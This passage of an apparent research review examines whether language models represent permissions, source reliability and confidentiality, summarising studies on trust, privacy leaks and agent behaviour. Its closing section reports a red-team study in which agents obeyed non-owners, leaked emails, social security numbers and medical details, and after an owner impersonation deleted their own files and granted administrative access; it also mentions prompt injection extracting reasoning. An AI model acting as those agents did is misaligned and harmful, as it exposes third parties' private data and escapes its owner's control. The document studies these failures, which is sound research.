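where each term is 1 or 0. If a traveller has set a limit of $100 and the fare is $80, the product is 1. If the fare rises to $120, the old payment is out of date. The software can calculate a new one, which is up to date but over the limit, so the product is 0 until the traveller raises the limit. If two people are travelling and one changes dates, the software cancels only the approvals that depended on the old date.

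The framework improved both safety and task completion with three language models on simulated airline and retail tasks. This doesn't show that the models can track permissions, because the record is outside them. But it suggests that a single direction for "permitted" in a model's activations would not be enough, because the model would also have to represent what each permission depends on.

Even systems outside the model rarely handle the withdrawal of permission well. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it or let it expire. An agent can therefore keep using a permission long after the person who gave it has changed their mind.

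A language model faces a further difficulty because the old grant usually stays in its input. If Monday's message gives Omar access and Wednesday's withdraws it, a model that tends to follow the later of two instructions, as the Qwen models in Laddha and colleagues' tests usually did, would correctly treat his access as withdrawn without representing permission at all. But it would also accept a Thursday message from Omar saying that his access is back. A test that distinguishes tracking permission from preferring the latest message would need sequences in which the latest message about access sometimes comes from someone with no power to change it.

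## Trust: whether a model can represent how far to rely on a source

A message about access can be true even if its sender has no power to change that access. If a colleague in marketing writes that payroll has withdrawn Omar's access, her message does not itself withdraw it, but it may accurately report what payroll did. The assistant may have good reason to believe her even though it should not take orders from her about access.

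### Believing a source and obeying it

To decide whether to believe a source, a model needs to estimate how likely the source is to be right. This is separate from estimating whether the source has permission to give an instruction, which determines whether the model should obey it. For example, a weather service can inform an assistant that it will rain but has no authority to cancel a delivery, while a manager has that authority even when wrong about the rain.

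Models' behaviour separates trust in a source's claims from the source's authority to give instructions, to some extent. OpenAI's ranking puts tool output last as a source of instructions, but in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), a false answer influenced models especially strongly when it appeared as the official result of a lookup tool. The separation is incomplete. Users have a right to direct the assistant but aren't generally better informed than a neutral third party, yet models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user.

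Philosophers often mean more than reliance by "trust". Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the need to leave things that matter in other people's care, such as a stamp collection that its owner can't always guard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baier held that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed and not only disappointed. People who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes disagreement about whether monitoring always rules out trust.

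Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people can trust what others say only because they stay alert to being misled. They compare this to walking through a crowded street without fear, which people can do because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. They therefore see vigilance as compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust.

An assistant that checks every email against company records is relying on the emails rather than trusting them, in Baier's sense, and for salaries reliance is enough. The assistant needs to estimate how far to rely on a source, and the estimate has to vary with the topic and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. A reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, and Joan is still an expert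 when she is selling a print, but she may have a reason to mislead you. Sperber and colleagues also distinguish understanding a message from accepting it. The assistant has to represent what an email claims without treating the claim as a fact.

### How prediction could teach reliability

A model can lower its penalty by learning which sources are reliable, because text from reliable sources predicts other text better. Suppose each training document contains a forecast of "rain" or "dry", followed by a report of the actual weather. Half the forecasts come from a service that is right 90 per cent of the time, and half from one that is right 60 per cent of the time. If a model ignores the source, the best it can do is treat every forecast as 75 per cent likely to be right, which gives an average penalty of 0.56 on the reported weather. Distinguishing the two services lowers that average to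 0.50.

A claim and the evidence for it often appear in different documents, so the model would have to store the claim in its parameters and draw on it later. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model would do this more with claims from a reliable source. They fine-tuned Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people whose names they had replaced with random aliases. Separate "definitions" stated who each alias was, for example that "xyz" was Cleopatra.

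Every definition began with one of two tags, each a meaningless string of six characters. Definitions with the reliable tag agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and those with the unreliable tag contradicted them. In a second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, so the tag was its only clue to whether a definition was accurate.

Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs with fresh tags and aliases. The training penalty was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well but made more use of those tagged as reliable. The preference disappeared when the tags were unrelated to accuracy in the first stage.

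This is evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from a reliable source, but not that the model represents the source when it answers. A linear probe on the activations for a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, except when the researchers put the alias before the tag. When asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on aliases defined with a completely new tag than on those defined with the reliable tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain why. The data were also artificial. In real training text, a source counts as reliable if it agrees with other text, and the researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories could make a bad source seem consistent with other text.

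### Conflicting sources

Later studies put the sources in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and asked which version was right. Because everything was invented, the models could not fall back on what they already knew. The researchers first measured the probability of answer A with no sources named, then attributed each table to a fictional source and measured it again:

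source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Each model was given the tables in both orders to cancel out any preference for position. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

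A model's answer about which source is more credible does not reliably predict which source it will follow. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model named one source as more credible, but its behaviour showed a significant preference for the other. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for real sources sometimes completely outweighed the content, and that simple prompts often failed to override those preferences.

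Stating a source's accuracy outright gives a clearer standard to judge models by. Suppose a source picks one of four answers, is right with probability *p*, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, its choice should change the log-odds of that answer against any other by

ln[3p / (1 − p)].

The shift should be 3.3 at 90 per cent accuracy, zero at 25 per cent, which is guessing, and negative below that, because the source's choice is then evidence against the answer. But in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models shifted substantially towards the source's answer at a stated accuracy of 25 per cent, and even at 0 per cent. Mentioning an answer seems to raise the probability a model gives it, regardless of who mentions it.

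Models differ widely in how much a source's stated accuracy affects whether they follow it. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed wrong answers to a source and measured how often models followed it. When the source's stated accuracy rose from 20 to 90 per cent, the rate of following rose from 1.3 to 58.6 per cent for Gemma and from 2.6 to 20.3 per cent for Claude, but changed little for GPT-5.4. A high rate isn't necessarily a fault, since a model that doesn't know the answer should follow a source that is right nine times out of ten.

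### Speakers with a motive to mislead

How far to rely on Joan depends on her interests rather than her knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models make this distinction. It starts with a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in an image. The second player sees a harder image with the same answer, guesses, and may revise the guess after seeing a number from the first player. That number is either advice from the first player or an answer that the second player secretly saw.

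GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet shifted their answers further towards a secretly observed answer than towards advice, as people do. They also shifted further when the rewards were cooperative than when they were competitive. But when the models reasoned step by step, they changed their answers more in every condition, and in most cases much more than people did.

Wu and colleagues then varied how close the person recommending a product was to the listener, from a stranger to a lover, and how much that person would earn from the recommendation, from nothing to $1,000. They compared the models' conclusions with a mathematical account of a speaker who cares about the total

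λ × (listener's benefit) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's benefit),

where λ is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone purely selfish. A listener who knows the payment and has an idea of λ can work out how much the recommendation is worth. Models without extended reasoning correlated with this account at above 0.78 and with human judgements at above 0.9. Reasoning models matched the account less well, at 0.32 to 0.72.

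On 300 real sponsored passages from YouTube videos, the correlation with the mathematical account fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially, so the models could use this information but did not reliably pick it out from the rest of the transcript. These are older models, and the experiments measured only behaviour.

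### Credibility in the activations

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text, represents the credibility of news brands. A probe separated credible from less credible brands perfectly at every layer, but it could have done so by recognising the names. Probes trained on random labels for the same brands averaged 0.64, which confirmed that memorising names was part of the explanation. A more careful probe predicted credibility scores for brands left out of its training, with an R² of 0.79 at layer 19. A classifier that saw only the letters of an unfamiliar name could hardly do as well, so this result passes the first of the four tests and probably the second.

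Patching gives some support for the third. Researchers took a prompt that named the *Enquirer* and replaced its last token's activation with the one from a prompt that named the *Daily Mail*. This had no effect on the model's judgement in the first 17 layers, but at layer 19 it began to carry over the *Daily Mail*'s higher credibility. The test covered only six articles, and the patch replaced the whole activation, including anything else the model associates with the newspaper.

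A brand's reputation is something a model can memorise. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, examined whether models also judge the evidence that a source gives. Six models read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention, and then gave their own estimate. The researchers measured the influence of one source, an analyst, as

(model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's estimate − average of the others),

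which is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst.

An analyst who disagreed with all the others had little influence with a bare claim, but much more after describing a plausible method. Valid statistics added further influence, and impossible ones added about 74 per cent as much. One impossible statistic was a margin of error far too narrow for the sample. Claude Opus 4.5 identified that flaw every time it reviewed the claim by itself, but in the threads the analyst's influence on it was almost the same with impossible statistics (0.67) as with valid ones (0.68). In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the margin was suspicious, then settled on 52 to 55 per cent. The analyst's figure was 49 and the others' about 82, so the analyst's influence was still between 0.82 and 0.91.

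Pradhan and Goley report that instructing models to check statistics made them rely less on valid and impossible ones alike. This overstates the problem for Opus 4.5, where one such prompt cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05.

The activations show a similar pattern. Probes trained on one topic and tested on another separated a suitable method from misplaced jargon with an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen 32B and 0.92 in OLMo 3.1. Probes for whether the numbers were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to guessing, although they had worked when the models read the claim on its own. The signal for method therefore passes the first test. Its transfer between topics makes a purely verbal shortcut less likely, but settling the second test would require testing a text-only classifier on the same transfer.

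Pradhan and Goley checked whether the models used the analyst's description by adding noise to its tokens and then restoring the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring early layers brought back much of the original estimate. This shows that the description influences the answer, but the restored activations contain the whole description, not just the analyst's credibility, so the result only partly meets the third test. The models clearly fail the fourth test, because they remain confident in an analyst who writes in the right style even when the analyst's numbers cannot be true.

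### Repeated, quoted and changed sources

Repeating a claim is a simple way to mislead a model about how much evidence supports it. Suppose a government agency is right 80 per cent of the time and a social media user 60 per cent, and they disagree about a question with two possible answers. The probability that the agency is right is then 0.73. If a second, independent user agrees with the first, the probability falls to 0.64. If the first user just repeats the claim, it should stay at 0.73.

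Schuster and colleagues found that when two social media users each supplied the same table, all 13 models switched from the government's answer to the users' answer, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. When one user supplied the table twice, the shift was still 30 points. But when a single table named both users as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, although the evidence was the same as with two tables. The models evidently responded to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many sources it had.

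A prompt warning against repetition helped but usually did not restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B on examples with newspapers and private individuals as sources, so that it gave the same answers when a table was repeated as it had given without the repetition. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 78 per cent in conflicts between government and social media sources, which were not in the training data.

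A reliable source quoted by an unreliable one is closer to the email in the salary example, which claims to report a decision by payroll. If a lookup tool is right 95 per cent of the time, and the person quoting it reports its answer faithfully 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of two answers at random, the quoted answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that a user's report of a tool's answer influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output, which is reasonable if the user is honest. No study seems to have varied the honesty of the person quoting while keeping the quoted source fixed, so it isn't known whether models rely less on a quotation when the person quoting is less honest.

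There also seems to be no study of a source that was honest until today. A running average of accuracy is a poor guide to such a source. Suppose an email account has sent 100 accurate messages, and its owner makes an honest mistake once in a hundred messages. There is one chance in a thousand that someone has just taken over the account, and an intruder would lie half the time. One false message raises the probability of a takeover to only 5 per cent, but three in a row raise it to 99 per cent, while the account's average accuracy is still 97 per cent.

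The nearest evidence is from *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), in which informants had identical records of correct forecasts but explained their skill differently. When an informant credited a spirit instead of a measuring post, all the models gave the informant's good record less weight on claims about the natural world. The models therefore use more than a count of past successes, but the comparison did not include a source that changed.

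Researchers could test whether a model's trust in a source changes by giving it the same true and false statements from that source in two orders, with the false ones either at the beginning or at the end. A model that only counted errors would trust the source equally in both cases. But a model that merely gives more weight to recent text would also pass this test, so a further version should keep the source's record perfect and change only the motive. For example, the text could show Joan being right about a hundred prints, then state just before her next opinion that she owns the print in question and wants to sell it.

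## Confidentiality: whether a model can represent who may be told

An assistant can have good reason to believe a message but no right to repeat it. Suppose Ben has depression and tells Ana in confidence, so that she can arrange his sick pay. Ana enters the diagnosis in the payroll system, where the assistant can read it. Her note is accurate, and she had the right to make it. But when Ben's manager asks why he is away, the assistant should not pass the diagnosis on. An access matrix shows who may open a record, but not what they may then tell other people.

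### The five parameters of a flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a theory of privacy that covers what people pass on as well as what they may see. In this theory, each part of social life, such as medicine, work or friendship, has its own norms about what information is appropriate and how it may be shared. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives an example in which it is appropriate for a patient to tell a doctor about a physical condition but not a salary.

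Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes every flow of information by five parameters: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information passes). Transmission principles include consent, sale, legal duty and confidentiality. The table describes three flows of the same diagnosis.

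| Parameter | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Sender | his doctor | his doctor | his doctor |
| Recipient | a nurse treating him | his employer | his employer |
| Information type | diagnosis | diagnosis | diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | in confidence, for treatment | without his consent | with his consent |

In these terms, confidentiality mainly involves the recipient and the transmission principle, but the other parameters can also change whether a disclosure is allowed. For example, Ben may tell his manager about the depression whenever he likes, but Ana may not, even though the recipient and the information are the same.

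Confidentiality is therefore different from secrecy. A doctor who hid the diagnosis from the nurse would keep it secret but put the patient at risk. Nissenbaum argues that an appropriate flow of information does not reduce privacy, and so rejects the common idea that people give up privacy for usefulness whenever information moves.

To represent confidentiality, a model has to combine the subject of the information with the people involved and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum notes that people don't ask their co-workers what they earn, while the tax authorities require everyone to report their income. A model that represented only that salaries are a sensitive subject would treat a co-worker's question and the tax authorities' demand alike.

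### Judging a flow and keeping a secret

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) introduces ConfAIde, a benchmark with four tiers based on this theory. In the first tier, the model judges how sensitive people consider an item such as a social security number. The second tier adds who collects the information and for what use, and the model judges whether this meets people's expectations of privacy.

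In the third tier, the model itself has to keep a secret. Emma has helped Oliver through a rare blood disease, and the two have kept it private. Jack is then frightened to learn that he has the same disease, and the model must write what Emma says to him. She could comfort Jack by telling him about Oliver, but Oliver has not agreed to that.

The fourth tier uses meeting transcripts. Three people discuss a secret they must keep from a fourth, such as a surprise party for her, and information everyone needs, such as a deadline. The fourth person then joins the meeting. The model's summary for all the attendees should include the deadline and leave out the party.

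GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.8 in the first tier but only 0.1 in the third. GPT-4 revealed the secret in 22 per cent of the third-tier stories and 39 per cent of the fourth-tier tasks, although the prompts included instructions to respect privacy. ChatGPT revealed it in 93 and 57 per cent respectively. Both models are long out of date, but the benchmark usefully distinguished judging someone else's disclosure from writing a reply that keeps a secret.

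### Probing for privacy norms

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for privacy norms in the activations of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-2. They generated 500 matched pairs of scenarios from templates. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression with a consulting specialist to plan treatment in the first scenario, and with friends at a dinner party in the second. The data subject and the information stay the same, while the recipient and the transmission principle change. They put each scenario into a prompt ending "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is" and recorded the activation at the last token.

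They first looked for a privacy direction with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For each pair *i*, they took the difference between the activations for the appropriate and the inappropriate scenario,

dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻,

subtracted the average of all these differences, and kept the direction of greatest remaining variation. On ConfAIde's second tier, this direction had an AUROC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Three directions together reached 0.77, and using five or ten did not help further. A linear probe trained only on the templates scored up to 0.84.

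Wang and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures privacy norms, but their linear probe is evidence against this. The probe also uses a single direction, defined by its weights, and it did better than the three PCA directions. The first PCA direction may have failed because they subtracted the average difference when computing it. This removes the shift common to all the pairs, which is where one would expect to find a general signal for "appropriate".

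The probes separated the templated scenarios almost perfectly, but a classifier that only counts words could probably do so too, since dinner parties appear in only one of the two classes. The transfer to ConfAIde is better evidence, because ConfAIde's second tier adapts vignettes from a legal study of what people expect. But Wang and colleagues did not train a text-only classifier on the same templates, so we don't know how much of the 0.84 comes from the wording.

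They next varied the information type, the recipient and the transmission principle one at a time, giving each of these parameters five values. The recipients were a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. For each parameter, they found the subspace formed by the four directions that best separated its values. A classifier limited to a parameter's own subspace identified the value almost every time. When limited to another parameter's subspace, it was 19 to 27 per cent accurate, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

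The models therefore keep the three kinds of information apart. We would expect this if the activations simply recorded which of five fixed phrases the prompt contained. A confidentiality norm depends on the combination of recipient and information. A payroll office may know Ben's salary but usually not his diagnosis, and a nurse may know the diagnosis but not the salary. Separate signals for "nurse" and "diagnosis" give a model what it needs to apply such a norm, but the subspace test does not measure whether the model combines them.

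### Leaks in role-play, and what steering did to them

Wang and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1's behaviour followed the norms in 200 role-play scenarios. The character should keep a secret in half of them and may legitimately share the information in the other half. In one scenario, the model plays Cameron, whom Alex has told about an eating disorder, and a colleague asks over lunch whether Alex is all right. GPT-4o-mini judged that the model disclosed private information in 85 of the 200 scenarios (42.5 per cent). If only the scenarios with a secret to keep could count as leaks, the model disclosed the secret in 85 of those 100.

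Wang and colleagues call this a privacy awareness gap, and it resembles the gap between detecting an injected command and resisting it. However, they recorded activations while the model judged a practice and counted leaks while it played a character. They did not probe the model just before it spoke for Cameron, so it may not have represented the norm in that setting. They also prompted it to respond as Cameron would, and many people in Cameron's position would gossip.

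They then steered the model along one direction for each parameter:

h′ = h + α(v_type + v_recipient + v_principle).

With α = 1, leaks in the role-plays fell from 42.5 to 5 per cent according to the paper's introduction and main table, but to 0.5 per cent according to its text and appendices. The reported relative reduction of 98.8 per cent matches the lower figure. Although the directions came only from templates, the same edit also affected leaks on ConfAIde's third tier and on PrivaCI-Bench, which is based on privacy law.

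| Model | ConfAIde: before | ConfAIde: steered | PrivaCI-Bench: before | PrivaCI-Bench: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 24.1% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 38.5% | 15.2% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| Mistral | 25.9% | 1.9% | 10.7% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2 | 23.7% | 43.3% | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Steering may have produced these reductions by leaving the model unable to write coherent replies. On 200 instructions unrelated to privacy, it lowered the coherence of Llama-3.1's replies from 4.76 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their helpfulness from 4.58 to 1.00. However, the judge rated 90 per cent of the steered role-play replies as appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with those scores.

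At a lower steering strength (α = 0.5), all three directions together cut Llama-3.1's leaks on ConfAIde to 2.6 per cent, but helpfulness on ordinary tasks was still only 1.04. Each direction alone raised leaks to between 53 and 63 per cent. Wang and colleagues infer that the directions complement one another. Another possibility is that a small disturbance weakens the model's usual caution, while a larger one stops it from answering properly. Their results for a single general privacy direction fit this second explanation, since at α = 0.5 it left helpfulness at 4.13 and raised leaks to 47.4 per cent. Random edits of the same size would have helped to decide between the two explanations, but the paper reports none.

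So a probe can read a signal about privacy norms from these models, at least when a prompt asks for a judgement. The steering results don't meet the third test, which requires the model's other abilities to stay roughly as they were. The fourth test would need scenarios whose wording suggests the wrong answer, such as one in which a consulting specialist asks about Alex only out of curiosity about a neighbour.

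### What the listener already knows

A model that applies the right norm still has to work out which replies would break it. Nissenbaum retells a story from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison about a priest who mentions that the first person to confess to him had admitted to a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and says he was the first to confess to him. The priest never named anyone, but a guest who has heard both remarks knows the man is a murderer.

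Let *S* be the secret, *K* what the listener already knows and *y* the reply. The reply gives nothing away if

P(S | K, y) = P(S | K),

that is, if the listener's estimate of the secret is the same after the reply as before. Because *K* differs between listeners, a reply can be harmless to one person and a full disclosure to another. The model would need some estimate of what each of them knows.

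Even a refusal can give a secret away. Suppose that one in ten absent employees has a mental illness. A manager asks the assistant about each of them, and it answers "no" for the healthy ones and "I can't discuss that" for the others. Hearing the refusal then raises the probability of illness from 0.1 to 1. If the assistant also refuses for a fifth of the healthy employees, the probability rises to

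0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.36.

It stays at 0.1 only if the assistant refuses equally often for both groups. So whether a refusal about Ben is safe depends on how the assistant answers the same question about everyone else.

ConfAIde tests part of this ability. It asks the model to list the characters who know the secret, a list that should include Emma but not Jack. It also passes Emma's reply to a second model and asks who is connected with the disease. If the second model names Oliver, the reply has leaked the secret. But the second model is given only the reply, so it would miss a hint such as "someone you play football with", which Jack could combine with what he already knows to identify Oliver.

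*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) set a harder task, in which two language agents had to tell each other a secret without revealing whose it was. In its published example, both GPT-3.5 and a model trained for social tasks revealed that the secret was their own. The larger benchmarks since then mostly record which facts reach a forbidden recipient. They don't record what the recipient knew beforehand, so they don't show how well current models keep track of it.

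### Secrets in written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, so they can reveal private information in the reasoning as well as in the answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models the profiles of invented users, each with 26 items such as age and health conditions. The models had to decide whether to share a given item for a purpose such as booking a restaurant. In the prompt, the researchers told the models to use placeholders instead of private values in their reasoning.

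The eight reasoning models almost never used placeholders for private data as instructed. Seven of them used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of their reasoning texts or less, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, did so in 5 per cent. Private data appeared in 19 to 78 per cent of the texts, depending on the model. According to Green and colleagues, the main cause is simple recall, as when a model considering whether to share the user's age writes the age down in its reasoning.

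On Nissenbaum's account, this breaks confidentiality only if somebody receives the reasoning. If software discards the reasoning unread, nobody has learned the user's age. But Green and colleagues found that a simple prompt injection could extract the reasoning, and that models sometimes put it in the answer by mistake. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 correctly used a placeholder and refused to give the age, but then started reasoning again inside its answer and wrote that the user was 41.

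When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of final answers with a leak fell by about 10 percentage points on average, but the share of reasoning texts containing private data rose by about 12 points. The models also shared less of what they should have shared, so the answers improved partly because the models became more cautious in general, rather than better at judging who may be told what.

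Newer models have the same weakness. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models with protected records about other people. Depending on the model, 3 to 49 per cent of replies exposed protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of its replies then exposed protected information in the reasoning, the answer or both. An instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference. Olmo 3 7B Think sometimes copied out protected records even when the question had nothing to do with personal data.

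A model can also infer a confidential fact that no single source contained. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) examined agents that combine harmless-looking fragments from several tools into a sensitive conclusion. Four models leaked such conclusions in 81.4 per cent of their final answers with reasoning on and 89.4 per cent with it off. In some further cases, the conclusion appeared only in the reasoning. Like the guest at Gavison's party, such an agent works out something confidential, but it then tells other people.

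### Secrets in stored memories

The problem is larger for assistants that remember earlier conversations, because they use one store of facts when writing to many recipients. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten imaginary users, each with an average of 147 remembered facts about matters such as money, health and relationships. The models wrote messages on each user's behalf for around 45 tasks, such as applying to a loan officer for a loan. The same fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate to share in another.

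The benchmark has two scores. Completeness is the average share of the necessary facts that a model passes on. The violation score is the share of facts that the model ever reveals where it shouldn't, in any task and in any of five attempts.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
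| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation score measures the worst case, so it sounds more alarming than a rate per message. If a fact leaks with probability *p* in each reply, the probability that it leaks at least once in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent and *n* is 200, that probability is 87 per cent. The worst case still matters to a user, because an employer who reads about a diagnosis once will still know about it afterwards.

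GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 9.6 per cent of the facts after one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and 25.1 per cent after five. Mireshghallah and colleagues call the behaviour arbitrary because the model leaked different facts in response to identical prompts, but it was not entirely random. If every fact had been equally likely to leak on each new attempt, five attempts would have exposed about 40 per cent (1 − 0.904⁵). Since the actual figure was lower, some facts probably leaked repeatedly while others rarely leaked.

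Mireshghallah and colleagues emphasise that models with fewer violations often leave out necessary facts too, as GPT-4o did. But GPT-5 passed on nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B with little more than a third as many violations, so models differ in how well they choose facts as well as in how many they share. GPT-5 often erred by choosing the right subject but including too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, it included 81.7 per cent of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14.3 per cent of the unnecessary ones. Telling models to be careful about privacy mostly made them share everything or nothing.

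The benchmark's labels are a weak point. GPT-5 decided which facts were appropriate while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and the benchmark kept only the cases where all three agreed. This removes many doubtful cases, but the remaining labels still come from GPT-5, which is also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the memories make sense only alongside other memories, and that a large part of the released data has no labels.

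Training can raise or lower the violation score. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that its method kept a small Qwen model's violations on this benchmark below 5 per cent after 48 tasks, compared with about 26 per cent before training. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful made it volunteer private memories, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Training for an unrelated purpose can therefore make a model worse at representing who may be told something.

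### Current agents

The most recent large test, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 12 agents built from eight models and four agent frameworks (the software that runs a model and its tools). Each agent had to complete 936 tasks that involved reading and writing in applications such as Gmail, Slack and a calendar. For every task, a written contract listed the protected facts and the people who must not receive them. The agents did not see the contract, so they had to infer the norms from the situation.

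In one task, someone in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a background-check record among the documents and included it in the message to the hiring manager, who did not need the record.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least often, letting at least one protected fact reach a forbidden recipient in 32.5 per cent of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked most often, in 94.4 per cent. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9 or 45.0 per cent, depending on the framework. All the agents completed at least 93 per cent of the tasks, so the leaks did not come from a general lack of ability. Running each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

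Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that a reader could understand without other documents. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked. These rates therefore don't estimate how often agents leak in ordinary use. The comparisons between agents are more informative, and they show that even the strongest models of autumn 2026 often leaked when the instructions encouraged oversharing.

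On average, the agents leaked 17.1 per cent of the protected credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of the social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of the booking details and 84.7 per cent of the personal preferences. Agents would produce this pattern if they responded to how sensitive the information was and much less to who would receive it. The pattern could also arise if card numbers are less useful in a briefing than someone's preferences. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the card number and the request the same and changing only the recipient, from the hotel taking the booking to another guest.

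## What this means for systems in use

Benchmarks such as AgentCIScope give an agent one task at a time and score the result. An agent in daily use also receives messages from strangers and keeps files and memories between conversations. In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with six such agents and trying to break them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases, most of which went wrong, and five in which the researchers tried to cause a failure but did not succeed.

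### Six agents and their owners

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, the person who had set it up and could change its permissions. The software included files about the owner and the agent's duties in the model's input on every turn. No separate check stopped an agent from doing what someone other than its owner asked.

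The agents complied with most harmless-looking requests from non-owners. Doug and Mira ran commands and transferred files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another non-owner told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, and most of the records had nothing to do with the person asking. When he asked for the contents, Ash also sent the text of nine unrelated emails. Jarvis refused to give out a social security number when a non-owner asked for it directly, but when asked for the whole email, Jarvis disclosed the number along with a bank account number and medical details.

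One researcher impersonated Ash's owner by changing his display name on the chat service Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash detected that the account's ID number had not changed and refused to comply. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash treated him as the owner, deleted its own stored files and gave him administrative access.

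The agents also refused correctly many times. One rejected more than 14 variations of a message that used fake system tags to claim authority. Another could edit stored emails directly, but refused to when a non-owner claimed that a bank account number needed correcting. Doug and Mira both rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which the email said the impostor controlled.

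### What the cases can show about representation

Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a stakeholder model, "a coherent representation of who they serve", who they deal with, who their actions might affect and what they owe to each. They argue that without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or coercively.

The diagnosis fits the models' behaviour, but the study cannot show that it is true of their internal states. Shapira and colleagues recorded no activations and state that they make no claims about internal representation. Ash may have had no internal representation of the fact that the man asking for emails was not its owner, or it may have had one that did not affect its reply. A more direct test would be to send the same request from the owner and from a non-owner, then compare the replies and the activations.

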